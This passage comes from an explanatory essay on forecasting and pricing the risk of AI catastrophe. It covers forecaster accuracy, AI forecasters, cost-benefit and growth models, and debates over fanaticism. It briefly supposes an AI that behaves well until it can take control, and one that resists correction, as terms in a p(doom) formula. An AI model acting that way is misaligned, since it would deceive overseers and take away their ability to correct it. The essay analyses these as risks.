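which averages about ε/4, or 0.0025. The variance of the lead is also about ε/4. After N questions, F is therefore ahead by Nε/4 on average, with a standard deviation of √(Nε/4). For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the average lead must be about 1.645 standard deviations, so

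N = 1.645² × 4/ε ≈ 1,080.

If the questions cover the whole range of probabilities, only 1 in 100 is below 1%, so it takes about 108,000 questions to supply the 1,080 that matter. With the Brier score the totals are about 810 and 81,000, so the trillion disappears as well. (These figures use a normal approximation and are only rough.)

The task gets harder if G's minimum is lower. The next table gives the number of shared questions needed with the logarithmic score, calculated the same way.

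| Lowest probability G will state | If every true probability is below it | If true probabilities range from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| 0.1% | 11,000 | 11 million |
| 0.01% | 110,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 1 in a million | 11 million | 11 trillion |

A test with a thousand rare events would be large but possible. The organisers could ask about coups, bank failures and severe earthquakes in particular places, and expect about five to happen. The results could show that someone who never gives a probability below 1% overestimates these risks, but not whether someone who gives 0.01%, LeCun's upper limit for AI catastrophe, should have said one in a million.

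The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. A thousand questions about bank failures in one year might all depend on whether there is a financial crisis, and would then be closer to a single question. Skill at forecasting coups, earthquakes or elections may also not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that nobody could detect when small risks in general are exaggerated, but they are right that no existing record shows who is exaggerating the risk of AI catastrophe.

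### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for how closely they predict each other's forecasts, so scoring them doesn't require waiting until 2100. Its inventors reason that a forecaster who doesn't know what the others will say should expect them to look for the truth, and so does best by looking for it too. In some trials, including one on the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

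It can't correct an error that every forecaster shares. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that a risk is 5%, and one of them finds a mistake in the usual argument and lowers her estimate to 0.1%. If she expects the others to miss the mistake, she will earn more by still reporting 5%. She would also earn more by reporting 5% if she had discovered that the risk was 40%.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the defence of the method assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict one another's forecasts. Both assumptions are reasonable for a Covid-19 policy, where a diligent forecaster can study infection data, but doubtful for AI catastrophe, because few forecasters changed their minds in the 2022 tournament and people can now easily copy its medians. Good results on Covid-19 are therefore weak evidence that the method would work for forecasting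 extinction.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The 169 participants in the 2022 tournament also answered questions with much earlier deadlines, partly to let the organisers see whether accurate forecasters held different views about extinction. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results.

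Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst of the tournament's groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. But individual participants did no better than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

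The participants' largest errors were about technology. They greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024, and they expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

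| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The four results are probably only modest evidence that the experts understand AI better than the superforecasters do. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column makes the results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', but this assumes that the results were independent. They probably had a common cause, since a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at reading too. If the four results are counted as one, the factor is only about 3.

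Scott Alexander reported on his blog Astral Codex Ten in November 2026 that some forecasting experts attribute the whole run of underestimates to one large mistake people made about AI between 2022 and 2026, which they will not necessarily repeat. Others suspect that the usual forecasting technique fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust slightly, while people who reason from a big idea do badly. In AI, the big idea that models improve predictably with more computing power may have been the better guide.

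Most later evidence supports the same conclusion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though slightly. One of the exceptions is SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecaster expected AI to reach 88% on it by the end of 2025, but the best result was 81%.

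So far, the tournament's results give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk to the AI experts' 3%. When the institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various long-term risks, all the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest. With so few questions, some of them about the price of hydrogen, the institute could have missed a real connection.

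This weakens an argument Narayanan and Kapoor made in 2024. They thought that if anyone was going to use the tournament's estimates, they should use the superforecasters', because past research had found that domain experts forecast less well. In this tournament the experts forecast equally well overall and better on AI.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will be easy to check, but it will test people's predictions about Bostrom as well as their predictions about AI.

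### AI forecasters

By late 2026, some of the best forecasters were AI systems. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. According to Epoch AI, some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and software generates others from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

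AI systems have also done well against people in open competition. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest with about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a system built by the company Preseen came third. By August, with the summer contest still running, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, according to Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen. He cautioned that the contests were closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

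Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute compares ever-improving models with forecasts that superforecasters made on a single occasion in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. Dominus (2026) points out in *The copier line*, a pseudonymous forum post, that entrants see the current market price when they answer a market question, and that none of the 527 entrants the benchmark had tested by August reliably beat that price. An AI system could therefore do well largely by staying close to the market. It would have no such help in forecasting extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that extinction would happen.

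In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes paying $8 for an AI system's estimate of the chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. It read 212 sources and answered 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is impressive, but it doesn't show that any of the estimates is right, because all three may rely on the same assumptions. This is also the weakness of reciprocal scoring.

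Testing forecasters on many cases is more practical with AI systems, because they can quickly forecast a thousand coups and bank failures, which few people would willingly do. Alexander reports that the institute is also testing AI systems on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times and count how often each outcome occurs, so they could in principle measure the true chance of a rare disaster in the game and see whether a forecaster exaggerates it. This would solve the problem of too few cases, but a forecaster who does well on Freeciv might still be wrong about AI.

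### From small harms to large ones

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Harford calls the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that four leading models (at launch, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro) estimate the chance of various disasters, and that the institute publishes the median of their answers. Each model does its own web research, and the institute repeats the exercise every week, according to the project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

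At launch, the models gave a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 6% chance by the end of 2050. Harford reported "under 5%" two weeks later, which may reflect a weekly update.

The 6% is three times the 2% from the institute's expert panel and about seven times the 0.88% from its superforecasters. The models' own estimates ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The institute defends the project partly by arguing that the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy on ordinary questions. But if forecasters with similar skill on ordinary questions can give estimates of catastrophe that differ sevenfold, that skill can't determine the estimates.

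The forecasts also include several types that AI systems have yet to master. For example, the models estimate how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected, an assumption that raised their estimates for 2030 by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Alexander says that when the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Nobody yet knows how well they forecast decades ahead. Like people, they have also underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, which Alexander counts among their failures.

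AIRO's most useful feature may be that the models also forecast smaller disasters, such as AI incidents that together kill 100,000 people or do $220 billion of damage. Harford points out that people can observe smaller losses, starting at around a thousand deaths or a billion pounds, and suggests that we might well learn something about the larger risks from them.

How much a smaller disaster should change estimates of mass death depends on how likely mass death is if the smaller disaster happens. The expert panel's answers for 2050 imply a chance of about 3.2%. If the smaller disaster happened tomorrow, the panel's estimate for mass death would therefore rise only from 2% to 3.2%. An expert who thought the chance was 50% would become far more worried, but the disaster would not show whether 3.2% or 50% was right.

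A long record of incidents could help people estimate that chance. Suppose that over ten years AI caused 100 incidents costing over $1 billion, 10 costing over $10 billion and 1 costing over $100 billion. Incidents would be ten times rarer at each tenfold increase in cost. If that pattern continued, an incident costing over $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, would happen about once in 10,000 years.

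Scientists estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts this way, but AI, unlike asteroids, becomes more capable from one decade to the next. The method also assumes that large and small AI disasters have the same causes. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts and superforecasters on the panel most often expected the smaller disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. If a faulty system blacked out a city, engineers would learn much more about faulty systems than about whether a superintelligence would try to take control, especially if it had reason to behave well until it could succeed.

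Small harms can therefore improve estimates of disasters that grow out of accidents and misuse, including the gradual collapse that Kasirzadeh describes. For a sudden takeover, forecasters need to look for more specific signs. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to find nearer-term events that would be informative about AI risk, and produced 75 forecasting questions. People can score the answers to such questions before any catastrophe happens, though the answers may settle little, as the institute's project with concerned and sceptical forecasters suggested.

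## Can AI catastrophe be put into a cost-benefit analysis?

Governments have to decide how much to spend on safety even when nobody knows which forecaster to trust. A highway agency considering a crash barrier compares its price with the value of preventing the deaths it is expected to prevent. Several economists have applied the same method, cost-benefit analysis, to AI. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that it supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without giving great weight to future generations. The simplest version of the analysis counts only people alive today.

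### The price of a small risk

Agencies don't put a price on any particular person's life. They look at what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. US agencies routinely use about that figure or more, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

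The United States has about 340 million people. A policy that cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would therefore be worth

340 million × $10 million × 0.001 = $3.4 trillion.

A policy that cut the risk of catastrophe by one in a million would be worth $3.4 billion, and a $100 billion programme would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 34,000. The population is known, and estimates of the value of a life mostly agree to within a factor of two or three. But nobody has evidence on whether such a programme would cut the risk by one in a thousand or one in a million, and the result depends almost entirely on that number.

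The calculation also applies the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from small risks, to a far larger one. At $10 million per life, the lives of all Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, over 100 times what they produce in a year, so they could never pay that much to avoid certain extinction. The method treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse.

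### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considered how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person by a proportion g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, Jones puts a year of life at $250,000 and consumption at $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a yearly risk of 1%, the risk costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, and people should accept it. As they get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. They should stop when v reaches g ÷ δ, which is 10.

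How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and every doubling closes half of the remaining gap. In Jones's units, life today then scores 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite consumption would improve life by only a sixth.

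| Curvature (γ) | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

With a γ of 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption. That is more than the 10% gain, so they should never switch the AI on. Jones says that both risk values are "completely made up".

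His second model avoids this input by working out the largest risk worth taking. AI now brings a single risk of extinction when people first use it, and the cutoff is

acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI).

Jones assumed that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI. The table shows the cutoffs for AI that raises growth to 10% and for AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once. In half the cases, AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

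| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Going from 6 to the ceiling of 7 is a gain of one-seventh of the maximum. Ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, after Jones discounts the future, which leaves one-fourteenth, or 7.1%. Longer lives raise the cutoff so much because the ceiling doesn't limit the gain from extra years. With a γ of 2, someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore reject an AI that only makes people rich and accept one that also halves the death rate. For this person, evidence about what AI can do for medicine would matter more than a better estimate of economic growth.

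### A budget for safety

In a 2025 paper, Jones takes the development of AI as given and estimates how much to spend on making it safer. He begins with Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of people and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year (about $85,000).

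If s is the share of GDP that people spend on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Remaining life is valued at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at the 2023 American level of $56,000 per person. Using what he considers cautious values for the other two inputs, Jones gets 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend close to 2% of GDP.

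His fuller model allows for diminishing returns. He assumes that the risk of extinction after ten years is 1% if nobody spends anything, and that spending can remove at most half of this risk. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. With these inputs, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a year's GDP would eliminate only a fifth of the removable part, the best budget falls to 7.2%.

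Jones then ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random. The average budget was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the runs gave at least 1%, but a third of all runs gave exactly zero. As with Bates's synthetic forecasts, these proportions only reflect the ranges Jones chose for the inputs, including a risk equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 2%.

The runs that give a budget of zero combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. At Jones's central values for the other parameters, spending is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade is above about 0.24%. A risk of 0.1% gives a budget of zero, and a risk of 0.3% gives about 2.7% of GDP, or over $700 billion a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median estimate of the risk that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 0.1% among superforecasters and 0.3% among experts. Those estimates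 concern a smaller disaster and an earlier date than Jones's risk, but an ordinary disagreement like this between forecasters can decide whether the model gives a large budget or none.

Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), his business school's magazine, that he couldn't say exactly how much to spend on reducing the risk but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". That is plausible if the risk is near 1% and money can reduce it. His model assumes a value for how much spending reduces the risk, without providing evidence for it.

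### Four unknown probabilities

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the risk into four parts. Their subject is transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. Let p₁ be the chance that it arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions, and p₃ the chance that an AI that takes over has goals incompatible with human flourishing. Even an AI with good goals might later need correction and resist it, and p₄ is the chance of that. Then

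p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the result is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. The two economists write that, to their knowledge, nobody has asked experts to estimate them. They therefore chose values that reproduce the overall figures given by well-known people such as Musk and Amodei, and warn readers not to attribute the components to those people. The values illustrate the formula but are not evidence for any p(doom), since many other combinations would give the same total.

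Growiec and Prettner, like Jones, calculate the largest risk worth accepting. They discount the future at 3% a year and assume that AI would raise economic growth to 30%. With their preferred γ of 1.5, people should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, apparently a slip.) The cutoff is 45% if γ is 1 and about 0.001% if γ is 2.

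These cutoffs fall much faster than Jones's as γ rises, mainly because of a hidden assumption about the value of life. Growiec and Prettner give life at the minimum level of consumption a value of zero, the same as death. Recalculating their table shows that it puts present consumption at about 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean a person could survive on about a dollar a year. With a γ of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's work. Substituting Jones's 6 raises their cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%, so someone with a p(doom) of 5% would favour building the AI instead of opposing it.

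They also estimate that, even with a γ of 1, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is the most people should pay to remove the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do. Unlike Jones's budget, it doesn't allow for the possibility that the money achieves little. It therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", although they may be right.

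One of their examples also confuses a conditional probability with an unconditional one. They claim that even LeCun's p(doom) of 0.01% would justify spending at least 10% of consumption a year. But they reproduce his estimate by assuming that a takeover is very unlikely, then calculate the spending as if the takeover had already happened. The chance of doom given a takeover is about 2%, roughly 200 times LeCun's figure.

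### Risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on his comparison of advanced AI with risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could develop treatments that reverse ageing. His simplest model counts only how long people now alive can expect to live. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when

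(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%.

If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The 97% figure therefore depends on a medical forecast at least as speculative as most estimates of p(doom). The figure is also only a threshold for average life expectancy. A 96% chance of dying today and a 4% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 56 years, but few healthy people would take that gamble.

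Bostrom's later models allow for waiting, discounting the future, a better quality of life and the diminishing value of extra years. Waiting makes sense if safety research is reducing the risk faster than people are dying of other causes. Suppose an immediate launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and five years of research would reduce this to 10%. With a death rate of one in forty a year, launching now gives an average of 1,120 years of life and waiting gives 1,117, which is almost the same. If the same research takes three years, waiting gives 1,172 years and is clearly better. The pace of safety research, for which nobody has a good estimate, can therefore matter as much as the present level of risk.

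In most of Bostrom's cases the best delay is at most a few years, and he often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Häggström, who is 58 and so might benefit from a quick cure for ageing, considers *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for rushing ahead, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. Bostrom told readers of a forum version of the paper not to fixate on the numbers, and that a complete judgment would need to include other important factors. Someone who cares about more than the lifespans of people now alive can't simply adopt his timetable.

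### Safer than what?

A cost-benefit analysis of a policy requires an estimate of how much the policy changes the risk, which p(doom) doesn't provide. Suppose Ann has a p(doom) of 50% but thinks a proposed safety institute would make no difference, while Ben has a p(doom) of 1% and thinks the institute would halve the risk. Despite his lower p(doom), Ben should value the institute at $17 trillion, counting only American lives, and Ann should consider it worthless.

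Estimating the change requires a baseline, a description of what would happen without the policy. Climate economists can compare a carbon tax with a world in which nobody reduces emissions for the sake of the climate. AI has no similar baseline, because making it useful also involves making it controllable. A company that wants to sell an AI accountant must stop it from inventing invoices, whether or not the company worries about extinction. A baseline in which companies make AI far more capable but do nothing to control it would include many products that nobody would buy.

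The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Suppose the risk would be 5% if nobody worked on control, 2% with the work companies would do anyway, and 1.9% if a government also paid for more research. Measured from 5%, the combined work reduces the risk by 3.1 points, worth about $105 trillion, but the government's programme accounts for only 0.1 points of that, worth $3.4 trillion.

Jones's spending model has a related difficulty. Its starting risk is the risk with no spending on safety. He supports his choice of 1% partly by citing surveys of AI researchers, but their answers may already allow for precautions. If so, the survey figures are too low for the model by an unknown amount.

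Regulators usually compare a new rule with their best forecast of what would happen without it, including what companies would do voluntarily. The same approach could work for AI, so cost-benefit analysis is possible without a baseline in which nobody takes precautions. But the analyst has to forecast how companies and other governments will respond. Public research might replace work that companies would have paid for, or lead them to release powerful systems sooner. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A policy could therefore increase the risk, and a high p(doom) doesn't show which policies would reduce it.

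### Can the expected loss be infinite?

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, had a more basic doubt about using cost-benefit analysis for catastrophes. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved that under certain conditions the expected benefit of protecting against disaster has no limit, a result he called the dismal theorem. A government would then have reason to spend almost everything it had on protection, and the usual comparison of costs and benefits would no longer work.

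The theorem combines two ideas. The first is that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. If γ is 2, reducing consumption to a tenth of its present level makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable. The second is that extreme outcomes may be unlikely but not unlikely enough. Suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance that consumption falls to a tenth, a 1-in-100 chance that it falls to a hundredth, and so on. The expected value of having one more dollar in these disasters is

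(0.1 × 100) + (0.01 × 10,000) + (0.001 × 1,000,000) + ... = 10 + 100 + 1,000 + ...,

which grows without limit. If each further step were instead a thousand times less likely than the last, the terms would be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and the total would be only about 0.11. Statisticians say that the first distribution has a fat tail and the second a thin one. Weitzman argued that scientists have too little experience of extreme climates to rule out a fat tail, and the same is true of superintelligence.

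William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result requires both a sufficiently fat tail and a value of consumption that rises without limit as people approach having nothing. Together, these conditions imply that people would pay any amount to remove the tiniest chance of having nothing. People don't behave this way; for example, they drive to the cinema although they could die on the road.

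Nordhaus's reply works well for models of human extinction. Jones gives death a score of zero, not minus infinity, so the extinction of all Americans has a finite cost of $3.4 quadrillion. Removing a one-in-a-billion risk of it is then worth $3.4 million, which doesn't justify bankrupting the country. Weitzman accepted that limiting the loss restores a finite answer, but he objected that the answer then depends heavily on the limit, which nobody knows how to set. The value of a statistical life offers a starting point for extinction, but not for a permanent dictatorship whose subjects would rather be dead, because that outcome needs a score below zero and no wage or price shows how far below.

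### Finding the inputs that matter

Economists who build these models can defend them without claiming that the numbers are right. Jones writes that *The A.I. Dilemma* is meant to clarify the economic forces involved, not to provide an exact answer. Building a model requires stating each assumption, and other people can then change one and see what happens. Readers can learn things this way that aren't obvious from a p(doom), such as that longer lives justify far more risk than greater wealth does, or that a government should care how effective its spending is as well as how large the risk is.

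The defence is sound but limited, because varying the inputs tests only those that somebody chooses to vary. Growiec and Prettner tried many growth rates, discount rates and values of γ, and concluded that their results were robust. In their main tables, they didn't vary how far people are above the minimum level of consumption, although varying it changes their preferred cutoff by a factor of more than fifty. Varying the inputs can also miss errors in the calculations. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's work to include the option of pausing AI. In August 2025 Houlden reported that his code hadn't always found the best length of pause, and that corrected code favoured pauses in some cases.

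The models are therefore better for choosing what to investigate than for setting a budget. Someone proposing a $100 billion safety programme could explain how it would reduce the risk by at least 1 in 34,000, the break-even figure. Critics could then check, for example, whether companies would do the same research anyway. Citing a p(doom) of 10% alone is not enough to estimate the programme's benefits, because that figure doesn't measure how much the programme would reduce the risk.

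## What happens when all future generations are counted?

Most of the calculations so far counted only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and those generations could contain vastly more people. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom argues that this makes even a tiny reduction in existential risk worth more than almost any present benefit.

### Bostrom's multiplication

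Bostrom starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the first war is much worse than peace and the second only somewhat worse than the first. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild a civilisation that might last another billion years.

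To put a number on this, Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each lives for 100 years, that gives

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

He then considers a cut in existential risk of "one millionth of one percentage point", or 1 in 100 million:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

The cut is therefore worth as much as saving 100 million people. Bostrom regards "at least 10¹⁶ human lives" as a conservative figure, because it leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. With those included, his estimate is 10⁵² lives. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being right and shrinks the cut in risk to a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which leaves

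10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom's paper values reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His own assumptions imply 10³⁰, which is ten billion times as many. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because either number is far larger than any benefit to people alive today.

Bostrom derives a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He states the moral assumptions behind the rule, which are that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it makes no difference when people live or whether they already exist. Some philosophers reject the last assumption. They think it is no loss if a happy person never exists, so they would leave potential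 future lives out of the calculation.

Even people who accept the assumptions cannot observe a change of 1 in 100 million in the risk of extinction, or tell whether a donation lowered the risk by that much or raised it. Bostrom himself thinks that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its effect on existential risk, "positive or negative", than through the lives saved. On that view, someone able to save a billion people would first have to ask whether those people's survival would make extinction more likely, and would have no way to find out.

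### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that if there is any chance that God exists, the infinite reward of heaven makes belief the better bet. Narayanan and Kapoor object that counting every life that might ever exist would likewise make existential risk everyone's top priority all the time.

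Bostrom's numbers are finite, so his argument is closer to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle he described in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a far greater reward. Suppose Pascal thinks the man has a one-in-a-trillion chance of keeping his word. A promise worth a quadrillion wallets then has an expected value of a thousand wallets, so Pascal should hand his over. If he lowers the probability, the mugger can raise the offer.

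Philosophers call the willingness to accept such bets fanaticism. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit must accept this, because

ε × V > v whenever V > v ÷ ε.

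If v is a million lives and ε is 1 in 100 million, V has to exceed 10¹⁴ lives, and Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ is a hundred times larger than that.

Wilkinson gives the example of a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research will almost certainly fail, but it might allow infinitely many happy minds to exist in the distant future. Even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the research has the higher expected value. Wilkinson admits that this conclusion goes strongly against his intuition.

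### The case for fanaticism

The best argument for accepting fanaticism is that every way of avoiding it looks worse. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. The person accepts, and the devil then offers a hundred years with a probability of 99.9% of 99.9%. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a tenth of a percent, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and dies that night.

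She can respond in three ways. She can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). She can refuse one of the exchanges, which means rejecting a tiny extra risk no matter how large the reward. Or she can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which gives up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

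The most natural response is to refuse an exchange. One justification is that value has a ceiling, so beyond a certain point extra years or lives add almost nothing. But then the value of helping people depends on how close the world already is to the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas object that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty can't be trivial merely because things went very well in a remote galaxy long ago. Wilkinson makes the same objection using ancient Egypt instead of a distant galaxy, and defends it against more recent criticism in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

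Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. But the intuition that each of the devil's exchanges is a good deal also concerns small changes in probability, so this evidence weakens it too.

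Fanaticism also has serious drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas argue that it leads to an obsession with infinity, in which any chance of an infinite reward beats every finite one. Any such chance would outweigh even Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, since that number is finite. A consistent fanatic would then have to neglect AI safety in favor of positronium research or Pascal's God, unless safety work offered a better chance of an infinite reward.

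### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another way to refuse the devil is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, such as one in a million. The simplest form of this rule fails in a lottery with ten million tickets. Each ticket has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning, so someone following the rule would ignore every possible result.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only those at the two ends, except to break ties. The repaired rule can handle the lottery, but it still counts an enormous benefit in full if its probability is just above the threshold and hardly at all if it is just below.

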